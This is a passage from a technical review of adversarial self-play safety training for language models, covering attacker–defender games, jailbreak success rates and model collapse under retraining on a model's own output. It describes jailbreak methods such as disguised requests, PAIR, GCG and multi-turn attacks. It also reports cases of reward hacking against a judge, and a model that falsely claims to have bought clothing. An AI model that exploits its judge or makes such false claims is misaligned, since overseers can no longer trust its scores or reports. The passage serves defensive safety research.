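The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They stopped training after 200 steps. By then, the judge rated nearly all of the defender's replies harmless, which they take as a sign that training had moved towards the safe region. But those replies were to the attacker at that stage of training, while a defender at equilibrium has to withstand every attacker the game allows.

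The training also differs from the game in the theorem. The faithfulness reward and a similar reward for correct formatting are not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft versions of rules about which policies are allowed, and argue that with large enough penalties the solution is close to the equilibrium of a game with strict rules. They did not measure how close the solution was to that equilibrium with the penalties they used. Their argument also leaves out the drift penalty and the extra fine-tuning data described below, both of which change what the model optimises.

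The proof changes one player while holding the other fixed, but when the attacker and defender share weights, an update can change both. A flexible enough model could still act as two independent players, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Finally, the game lasts one turn, but a request that is harmless in one context can complete something harmful in another. La Malfa and colleagues prove that in conversations where this happens, a defender that sees only the current request cannot be both perfectly safe and helpful. Showing the defender a fixed number of recent requests does not solve the problem in general, because the important one may have come earlier.

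### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One Llama was the ordinary instruction-tuned model, and the other was an "abliterated" version with its tendency to refuse removed. They used 14 safety evaluations, 11 with fixed prompts and three with automated attacks that adapt to the model.

The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column is the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a strong reference model.

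| Model | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Plain harmful requests that succeed | Disguised harmless requests answered | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 2.2 → 0.5 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 2.7 → 0.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 6.3 → 0.3 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
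| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1 → 24.0 | 55.3 → 1.9 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 95 percent matches the result for plain harmful requests on the ordinary Llama model, where attack success fell from 6.3 to 0.3 percent. The model already refused nearly all of these requests before training. On disguised requests, attack success against the same model fell by 68 percent, but more than a fifth still worked. The Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters still failed on about half of the disguised requests.

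The adaptive attacks, which Liu and colleagues ran on the three Qwen models, also became less successful. The success rate of PAIR, which revises its prompt after each reply, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent on the 14-billion-parameter model. A multi-turn attack remained much more effective. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, it achieved 44 of 50 harmful goals before training and 40 afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. Self-RedTeam training had included only single-turn conversations.

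Because WildGuard supplied the rewards and also scored some of the tests, a model could have learned to exploit WildGuard's errors. Liu and colleagues offer evidence against this. Improvements also appeared on the adaptive attacks, which other judges scored. The researchers then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard. This version did better than the one trained with WildGuard on 8 of the 11 fixed measures, but slightly worse on both measures of harmless requests.

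*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, provides a more independent check of the published 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, using GPT-4o as the judge. Disguised WildJailbreak requests succeeded against the model 41.1 percent of the time, down from 69.6 percent for the original model. But on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from real users, the rate was 36.3 percent for both models. Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0 to 22.2 percent on that test, so at least part of the gain depends on who measures it and how.

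### Does the attacker help?

Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, on a fixed set of requests, to find out whether the attacker mattered. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B on the same measures as before. The "added data" are ordinary conversations included in the same training run.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Disguised harmless requests answered | Conversation quality |
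|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Defender only, with added data | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play with added data (Self-RedTeam) | 37.2 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

On this model, Self-RedTeam was 17 percent safer on average than defender-only training with the same added data. The advantage was less clear on other models. Of the nine measures of harmful requests, Self-RedTeam did better on eight with Qwen2.5 3B, seven with the 14B model, three with the 7B model and two with the ordinary Llama. Some of these differences are tiny. Self-RedTeam did better with all five models only on disguised requests from WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, which was also the source of the seeds.

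The comparison is probably also biased towards self-play. Liu and colleagues set aside WildJailbreak's disguised requests for testing, so the fixed dataset seems to have contained only plain ones, leaving the defender-only model with no practice on disguised requests. Its weaker performance shows that such practice helps, but a fixed set of good disguised requests might have worked as well as self-play.

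The added data were 30,000 harmless prompts with answers the model had written before the safety training. The model also wrote a chain of reasoning that might have led to each answer, and a classifier removed the few examples that contained harmful text or wrongful refusals. This again uses a model's clean behaviour as a target, here to preserve the quality of its conversation while the game changes how it handles harmful requests. However, the added data raised attack success on disguised requests from 27.2 to 37.2 percent.

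Liu and colleagues say that training on the game's rewards alone may harm conversation, but judging from the table, the required reasoning format seems to have caused most of the decline. Self-play without private reasoning kept a quality score of 37.7 with no added data, while the score fell to 22.5 in defender-only training with reasoning. The other Qwen models and the ordinary Llama show the same pattern. The added examples included reasoning in the required format, so they may have helped mainly by teaching the model to use that format well.

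Private reasoning still helped Llama. After self-play without it, the ordinary version answered only 52.8 percent of the disguised harmless requests. With reasoning, it answered 85.2 percent, and the added data raised this to 93.6 percent.

There is better evidence that training against a learning defender keeps the attacks varied. Self-play attacks were 17.8 percent more diverse, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. GPT-4o also sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 published categories. One category made up 86 percent of the attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, while no category made up more than 30 percent of the self-play attacks. Liu and colleagues calculate the effective number of strategies as $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution across categories in bits. This number was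 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for training against a fixed defender.

Self-play increased the diversity of attacks by only about 4 percent over the untrained model, so most of the 17.8 percent gap between self-play and the attacker trained alone seems to come from the latter becoming repetitive. The paper also claims that self-play found new kinds of attack, on the grounds that its text was almost three times as surprising to the original model as the baseline text. In the main text, the baseline is the attacker trained alone, but in the appendix the same figure belongs to the untrained model. Whichever is correct, unusual wording can make a text surprising even when its strategy is familiar.

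### The case for two models

Paulus and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, object to using one set of weights for opposed roles. An update meant for one role can affect the other, which may make the attacks weaker or less varied. In an extreme case, the attacker learns to refuse as the defender does and stops producing attacks.

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues found that the attacker refused 25.3 percent of the time with the ordinary Llama model and 7.2 percent with the abliterated one, compared with at most 0.1 percent with the Qwen models. They attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much, and note that the defender improved anyway. Sharing weights is probably not the whole cause, since Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama also refused to act as a separate attacker. But because they used two models, they could start the attacker from the abliterated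 version and the defender from the ordinary one, which is impossible with a shared model.

Attacker training can also interfere with the model's role as defender, which may matter more once the model is released. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is by definition an unsafe defender. Liu and colleagues accept that their trained model needs extra protection against misuse of its attacker role. They suggest adding instructions that block the attacker's prompt format, monitoring the output with a classifier and restricting access to the weights. With separate models, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

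Liu and colleagues used one model because a second would double the memory required or force the developer to keep moving weights on and off the processors. They also wanted the model to find and correct its own weaknesses instead of adapting to an outside attacker's patterns. Each training run took roughly two to four hours on four high-end processors.

### How AdvGame works

In AdvGame, a two-model system by Paulus and colleagues, the attacker writes two versions of a seed request each round, and a judge checks that each keeps the original meaning. This check is stricter than Self-RedTeam's comparison of labels. It is needed because the judge later compares the replies with the seed request, without seeing the rewritten one. If the attacker changed the subject, the judge would see a good answer to the new request as an evasion.

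The defender then writes two replies to each faithful version, and the judge chooses the more helpful one if the seed is harmless, or the better deflection if it is harmful. A deflection stays on the subject and offers safe related information without fulfilling the request. The judge is instructed to give a plain refusal a low score, whereas Self-RedTeam gives it the full reward.

The system scores each of the attacker's versions of a request by the winning reply to it, reversing the standard used to pick that reply. A version of a harmful request scores higher if the reply is more compliant, and a version of a harmless request scores higher if the reply is more evasive. Both models then learn from their own pairs of winners and losers through direct preference optimisation. To make training more stable, slowly changing averages of the two models write the text for the next round.

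AdvGame's rewards are deliberately not zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. In AdvGame, gibberish is a bad result for both players, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which trains a single model in both roles, argues by contrast that zero-sum rewards stabilise training and prevent degenerate solutions in which both roles improve their scores together.

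AdvGame also has an equilibrium result, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Under simplifying assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the defender responds as though it knew the original seed and whether that seed was harmful. The real defender has to infer both from the rewritten request.

Paulus and colleagues have the judge compare two replies because language models do this more reliably than they score a single reply. When the judge scored replies individually, the rewards during training rose, but the finished defender was less safe and less capable, which they interpret as reward hacking. A smaller judge also gave higher rewards, which they treat as a similar warning sign. The attacker did slightly better without written reasoning, whereas in Self-RedTeam reasoning made the attacks more varied.

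### How much does sharing weights matter?

The table compares the two systems on Qwen2.5 7B, using percentages from Paulus and colleagues. The last column shows a version of AdvGame that learns from numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does. GCG is an automated attack that uses the model's internal calculations to construct often unreadable text.

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame with preferences | AdvGame with scores |
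|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that succeed (HarmBench) | 11.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| Disguised harmful requests that succeed (WildJailbreak) | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| GCG attacks that succeed | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 32.9 |
| Disguised harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Conversation quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 25.4 |

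AdvGame with preferences resists readable attacks much better than Self-RedTeam but answers slightly fewer harmless requests. It has no advantage against GCG, which Paulus and colleagues did not design it to resist. Training reduced helpfulness much more on Llama, which answered 98.8 percent of disguised harmless requests before training and 69.9 percent afterwards.

These results cannot show how much of the improvement comes from separate weights, because AdvGame also changes the rewards, the preferred response to harmful requests, the judge and the learning method. Its judge for the Qwen experiments had 32 billion parameters, compared with WildGuard's 7 billion. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours, while a typical Self-RedTeam run used 8 to 16 processor-hours on the same type of processor.

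The version with numerical scores is a closer match to Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues name its separate weights and non-zero-sum rewards as the main differences. The table shows that this version resisted disguised requests and PAIR better than Self-RedTeam, but did worse against plain harmful requests and GCG. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of either difference, because both changed at once, along with the judge and the amount of compute.

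The Llama comparison may also be unfair because the Self-RedTeam model that Paulus and colleagues trained for it may have started from the abliterated Llama. It would then have begun with weaker safety and lower general ability than AdvGame. Its results on general tests are similar to the abliterated Llama's. On MMLU, it scored 64.8 percent, compared with 65.5 for the abliterated model, 69.3 for the ordinary one and 69.1 for AdvGame's defender.

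So neither paper compares the two designs with everything else held constant. A fair test would run the same game twice, once with shared weights and once with separate ones, using the same judge, rewards and compute. It would also start both roles from the same model, because otherwise a difference between the starting models could explain the result.

La Malfa and colleagues, who include two of Self-RedTeam's developers, use a design between the two. They keep one large model frozen and train a small set of added weights for each role. Updates to the attacker leave the defender unchanged, and a developer can remove the attacker's weights before release. The researchers applied this to three base models in games lasting several turns, and report that both roles became stronger, including on harmful goals that did not appear in training. The design needs memory for only one large model, and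 both roles start from that model, so it has both advantages that Liu and colleagues gave as reasons for sharing all the weights.

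## Loss of variety when models are retrained on their own output

A developer can repeat any of these schemes, each time taking new targets or perturbations from the model that the previous round produced. Each round's training data is then a sample of the previous model's output, and every sample omits some of what that model can produce. When these omissions build up over many rounds, the result is called model collapse. It occurs even in models far simpler than a language model.

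### A bell curve that shrinks

Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. They then discard the numbers, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve and repeat the process.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. They lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 99/100. After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is

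$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^k\sigma_0^2.$$

After 100 rounds, about 37 percent of the original variance is left on average. A few runs with unusually large variance raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13 percent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still loses nearly two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance converges to zero with probability 1 even when the estimates are unbiased. The mean also wanders, so the fitted curve drifts away from the original.

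Values far from the centre are lost first. In the original curve, about 1 value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. If the variance falls to 37 percent of its original value and the centre does not move, only 1 in 1.4 million lies that far out.

In robustness training, the middle of the distribution contains common perturbations, such as typos and familiar role-play wrappers, and the tail contains rare ones, such as an instruction hidden in a file's metadata. The rare ones matter most because the model has had little training on them and an attacker needs only one that works. Their loss is also easy to miss because they barely affect the average score.

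The same thing happens with distinct types of attack. If one type makes up 1 percent of the data, a sample of 100 attacks has a 37 percent chance of containing none of it. A model trained only on a sample without that type would never produce it again. Shumailov and colleagues show that a process like this ends with a single surviving type, and that each type's chance of surviving equals its original share, so the 1 percent type has a 99 percent chance of eventually disappearing.

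### From bell curves to language models

Shumailov and colleagues also gave the first broad demonstration of this loss in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the training text, they had the model generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and used it to generate another, continuing for nine generations.

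Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The model's perplexity on real articles fell from 115 to 34 after fine-tuning on real text. Training on model output alone then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's data included a random 10 percent of the original text, performance worsened only slightly.

Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits of various colours. Later generations more often produced text to which the original model gave a high probability, but they also produced some sequences that it would almost never have written. The data lost genuine rare content and gained errors, which a measure of how unusual the text is could count as variety.

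The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. This may have sped up the loss of variety, because beam search reduces variety even before the next model trains.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier studies discarded the old data in each round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. For every model they tried, test error rose over the generations when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, and stayed level or fell when the stories were added to it. With replacement, error rose faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, a setting that favours probable words, which supports the suspicion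 about beam search.

They then proved a similar result for linear regression, which predicts an output from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. Each round generates $T$ examples from the last fitted model and adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ fits, the expected test error is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}.$$

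The first formula comes from an earlier paper, *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024). In the second, batch $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645.

The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle column shows a compromise that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed, in which the latest model writes the whole dataset, but the dataset grows each time.

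| Models fitted so far | Latest batch only | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the regression result by showing that the error grows without limit under replacement and that accumulation prevents this, with probability 1 as well as on average.

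Rare kinds of data can disappear even when the average error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained an image model on face photographs. With accumulated data, its error rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in broad features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and other accessories. Rare perturbations could disappear in the same way from a dataset that looks good on average.

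*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This and the optimistic result can both be right, because the papers mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed data with the same amount of real data and finds a lasting extra error. In the table, too, keeping all the data limits the damage but never makes a later model better than the first, which would require information from outside the loop.

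### How accurate must a filter be?

A gate can add that information if its judge draws on knowledge that the model lacks. The literature on collapse calls this judge a verifier.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate a verifier must be in a simple case. A classifier learns to sort items into two classes from labels that a model wrote. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a right label and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if

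$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad(1-p)\,\phi>p\,\psi.$$

The verifier must keep more right labels than wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 labels are wrong, and it keeps 60 percent of the right labels and 20 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 18 right and 14 wrong, which is enough. If it kept 30 percent of the wrong labels, 21 would remain, and the classifier would learn the opposite of the truth.

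This standard is lenient, but it depends on labelling errors averaging out. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that these errors are independent random noise. A judge that misses the same kind of attack every time makes systematic errors, and training on more of its labels only reinforces them.

A model's own confidence may also be a poor filter. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a program can check. The model produced 50 candidate answers to each problem, and at least one was accurate to within 1 percent on 60.4 percent of problems. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was that accurate on only 19.2 percent. A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. When Llama 2 wrote news summaries, using Llama 3 to select among them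 gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

A model retrained on its own output needs very little outside help if a perfect verifier filters that output. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which the model makes several attempts at each prompt and a check keeps one that is right. If no attempt is right, the prompt goes to an outside source, such as a human labeller, which only has to answer a fixed share $\beta$ of these prompts correctly. All the data stay in the training set. If $\beta$ is 10 percent, the paper's formula guarantees 95 percent accuracy after 58 rounds, with about 150 attempts per prompt for a set of 1,000 prompts. The guarantee covers only the prompts in that set and assumes that the check never errs. A program can check arithmetic almost without error, but no classifier is that reliable at detecting harmful advice.

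### What an imperfect filter does over many rounds

Yi and colleagues studied a verifier whose estimate of the truth is wrong. In their regression model, the verifier accepts an example if the output is close enough to what that estimate predicts. One round of filtering can help even if the estimate is slightly wrong, because it removes random error and introduces only a small bias. Repeated rounds pull the model towards the verifier's estimate, whether or not it is correct, and the model eventually reaches it if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

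For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the model's distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.5, then 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then climbs towards 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would report a success, but by the tenth round the model would have lost about 43 percent of that improvement. A model that started at 10.2 would get worse from the first round.

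An experiment on handwritten digits fits this account. The generator started with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the most realistic tenth of its output, as scored by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images. Its best score on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator plateaued early or got worse. The improvement therefore depended on human-made data that reached the generator through the verifier.

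Yi and colleagues also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping only the summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model's scores rose and then levelled off. Without this filtering, the scores stayed around their starting value, so retraining on unfiltered output does not always cause a visible decline within a few rounds.

A filter can also be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) considers a verifier that measures the error in every answer exactly and accepts answers whose error is below a threshold. When training updates all the weights of the paper's regression model and the threshold is tight enough relative to the noise in the generated answers, repeated rounds shrink the original error geometrically. When training updates only some of the weights, tightening the threshold first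 lowers the error and then raises it, because too few examples pass. Too little noise can also be a problem, because the filter then mostly accepts examples that the model already fits well and can learn little from. Developers who filter self-written answers therefore have reason to check how many pass and how much those answers differ, as well as how many are right.

This work answers much of the question about accuracy, at least in simple models. A filter can prevent collapse and even improve the model, but a biased filter eventually limits or reverses the gain. Loss of variety remains a problem. Yi and colleagues found that their digit verifier rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of image that were hard for the generator to produce. They also cite a theoretical result by Ferbach and co-workers, in which repeatedly selecting the outputs that people prefer raises the average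 reward to its maximum and destroys diversity. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result by Qiao and co-workers that biased selection can speed up collapse. A robustness gate that accepts only attacks its judge can recognise as valid would have the same bias against unusual attacks.

### Stalling, a different failure

In model collapse, the model keeps changing for the worse. In stalling, it stops changing in any useful way. The standard example is SPIN, a fine-tuning method that Chen and co-workers introduced in 2024. The model answers prompts that already have human answers, and training teaches it to prefer the human answer $y^+$ to its own answer $y^-$. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round. The loss for each pair is

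$$\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad z=\lambda\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\theta_t$ is a frozen copy of the weights from the start of the round and $\lambda$ sets the scale. If the model's answers become indistinguishable from the human ones, the pairs no longer favour any consistent change and the training signal fades.

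Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, found that SPIN stalled long before that point. After the first round on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, the probabilities of the model's answers hardly changed between rounds but remained far from those of the human answers. Part of the problem was that SPIN often trained the model toward human answers that were no better than its own. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated about 30 percent of the model's answers as equal or superior to the human ones.

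DNPO makes two changes. First, GPT-4o-mini scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer, whoever wrote it. Second, DNPO adds noise to the frozen copy's scores for each possible next token in the rejected answer. A small network learns how much noise to add by training to raise the loss while the language model trains to lower it, and a penalty keeps the noise from growing too large.

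At the start of a round, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so without the noise $z$ is zero and the loss is about 0.69 for every pair. The formula therefore does not support, for the start of a round, what Yang and colleagues say, which is that the noise is needed because the human answers start out much more probable than the model's own, making the loss and the updates small. The noise can still strengthen the updates. Each pair's update is scaled by $1/(1+e^z)$, which starts at 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, if the noise lowers the log-probability that the frozen copy gives the rejected answer by 10, $z$ becomes −1 and this factor rises to 0.73. The factor can never exceed 1, so at the start of a round the noise can at most double it.

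DNPO's gains were modest but continued over three rounds. Zephyr-7B averaged 58.7 percent on six tests of knowledge and reasoning before either method was applied. SPIN raised the average to 59.6 in its first round, but it then fell to about 58.6. DNPO, starting from the model produced by that first SPIN round, reached 61.2. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 51.4 to 51.7 with SPIN and 52.8 with DNPO. Both changes helped when Yang and colleagues tested them separately.

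In the last round, GPT-4o-mini preferred Zephyr's DNPO answers 57.5 percent of the time and its SPIN answers 28.1 percent. That comparison is biased towards DNPO, because the same judge had labelled its training pairs. The judge's preferences are also debatable. One prompt asked for a review of a recently bought piece of clothing. In the human-annotated answer, the assistant said it could not buy clothes, while the model described a blouse it claimed to have bought. Yang and colleagues present the model's answer as better, but a developer who cares about honesty might not want it as a training target.

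### What carries over to robustness training

Single-pass consistency training cannot collapse round by round, because it has only one round and people still supply the clean prompts. The applicable results concern a single round. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a finding that fitting a statistical model to another model's output, instead of to the original data, usually doubles the variance of the estimate. Feng and colleagues' threshold and Yi and colleagues' trade-off between bias and random error also describe one round. They help identify what to check in a gate but can't predict the size of the effect, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model instead of fitting everything anew.

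When consistency training uses fresh targets for every release, each model's clean answers come from a model that learned from its predecessor's answers, so the results on repeated retraining are relevant. Keeping all the old data would protect variety, but it would also keep the stale targets that Irpan and colleagues warn about. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the old prompts and perturbations and regenerating only the answers. If the same classifier screens the answers every time, Yi and colleagues' result suggests that its blind spots will matter more with each release.

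The bell curve and the regression formulas are only analogies for self-play. An attacker in reinforcement learning learns to repeat whatever earned a reward, rather than refitting itself to a random sample of its past attacks, so it can lose variety through entropy collapse even with unlimited samples. DNPO is also a loose analogy. Its noise changes probabilities inside the training loss, not the prompt, and none of its six tests measures resistance to perturbed prompts.

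## Collapse in self-play between a question writer and a solver

Most of the evidence on how self-play breaks down comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answers. In these experiments, a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. An attacker resembles a proposer because both earn reward when another role fails. But none of these experiments measured resistance to perturbed prompts, so applying their results to robustness training is an inference.

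### Rewarding the right difficulty

If a proposer earned reward simply for the solver's failures, it could write impossible questions. Many systems therefore pay it most when the solver succeeds about half the time. R-Zero, a system for mathematics that Huang and co-workers introduced in 2025, does this without an answer key. The solver answers each new question several times, and $s$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The proposer's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

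$$r_P=\min(s,\,1-s).$$

A question on which five of ten answers agree earns 0.5, and one on which nine agree earns 0.1. After some training, the proposer writes a large set of questions, a filter keeps those with moderate agreement, and the solver trains on them. The two phases make up one iteration.

The target is a success rate of one half because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same question, and their scores differ most when half succeed. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt is better than the others and the solver learns nothing.

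Training also needs a reference answer for grading the solver's attempts. Absolute Zero, by Zhao and co-workers, uses questions about short computer programs and runs each program to get the true answer. R-Zero has no such check, so it treats the solver's majority answer as correct.

The exact difficulty target may matter little. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero so that it peaked when the solver succeeded half the time. Final accuracy on their validation questions fell by 2 percent. They suspect that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system.

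### When eight of ten answers agree on a mistake

Suppose the proposer asks, "A coat costs 80 euros after a 20 percent discount. What did it cost before?" The right answer is 100. The solver makes ten attempts. In eight of them it adds 20 percent to 80 and answers 96, and in the other two it answers 100. The majority answer, 96, becomes the label.

The eight wrong attempts now score 1 and the two right ones score 0. GRPO subtracts the average score, 0.8, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.4. Each wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.5 and each right one gets −2, so training makes 96 more likely and 100 less likely. Once all ten attempts give 96, every advantage is zero and learning on this question stops. By then, the average reward has risen from 0.8 to 1 and accuracy has fallen from 20 percent to zero.

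If eight of the ten attempts had produced 100, the same procedure would have corrected the other two. Training on majority labels reinforces the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct, much as consistency training reinforces the model's answer to the clean input.

The proposer earns the same reward for a question on which half the solver's attempts agree on a mistake as for one on which half are right. A question with no definite answer also earns that reward if it happens to split the solver's attempts in the same way.

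Agreement on wrong answers is one of four failures that papers often describe together as collapse:

| Failure | What happens | Why a developer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | A role produces nearly the same output every time | Accuracy can rise at the same time |
| Narrowing proposer | The proposer keeps returning to a few kinds of question | The questions in any one batch can still differ |
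| Repeated skill | The story and numbers change, but the method of solution does not | Measures of shared wording show plenty of variety |
| Agreement on wrong answers | The solver settles on a mistake | The solver's reward rises |

### Entropy collapse in each role

Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's next token is. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, and if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Chae and colleagues tracked entropy while training Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in the Absolute Zero loop, where one model is both the proposer, which writes the questions, and the solver. Entropy fell in both models, and it stayed higher for the proposer than for the solver throughout.

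Entropy fell more slowly when the 3-billion-parameter model was no longer updated in its role as question writer. The paper suggests this is because the usual setup applies two sets of updates to the same weights. It recommends rewarding entropy directly or encouraging more varied questions, but does not test either.

They also let the trained and untrained models make many attempts at each test problem. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts. The untrained models solved slightly more when given many, but that difference was not statistically significant. Training seems mostly to have helped the models find solutions in fewer attempts that were already within their reach. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot produce solutions that have zero probability under the original model. Language models give almost every text some probability, so in practice the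 limit applies to solutions that are too rare to turn up during training.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) found that entropy collapse in the solver can also stop the proposer from learning. The experiments used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, and for each unsolved theorem the proposer wrote a simpler, related problem as practice.

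With CISPO, which compares groups of attempts as GRPO does, the solver soon became almost deterministic and proved most problems on either all eight attempts or none. The proposer received no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from, and the system ended up no better than CISPO without a proposer. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time. The solver's entropy then stayed stable, and the proposer kept learning.

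### New wording, same problem

R-Zero groups questions in the current batch that share much of their wording, and penalises the repetition. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, point out two ways around this penalty. The proposer can reuse a question from an earlier iteration, because the penalty compares only questions in the same batch. It can also change a question's wording but keep the same equations, for example by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

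In a test of R-Zero on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o compared the new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be repeats rose from 71 to 84 percent during training, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell.

R-Diverse keeps a memory of past questions and penalises a new question for being close to any one of them and to all of them on average. It compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, a second model turns the program into a vector, and questions with similar vectors count as repeats. To limit forgetting, R-Diverse draws 30 percent of the solver's training data from old questions.

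The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

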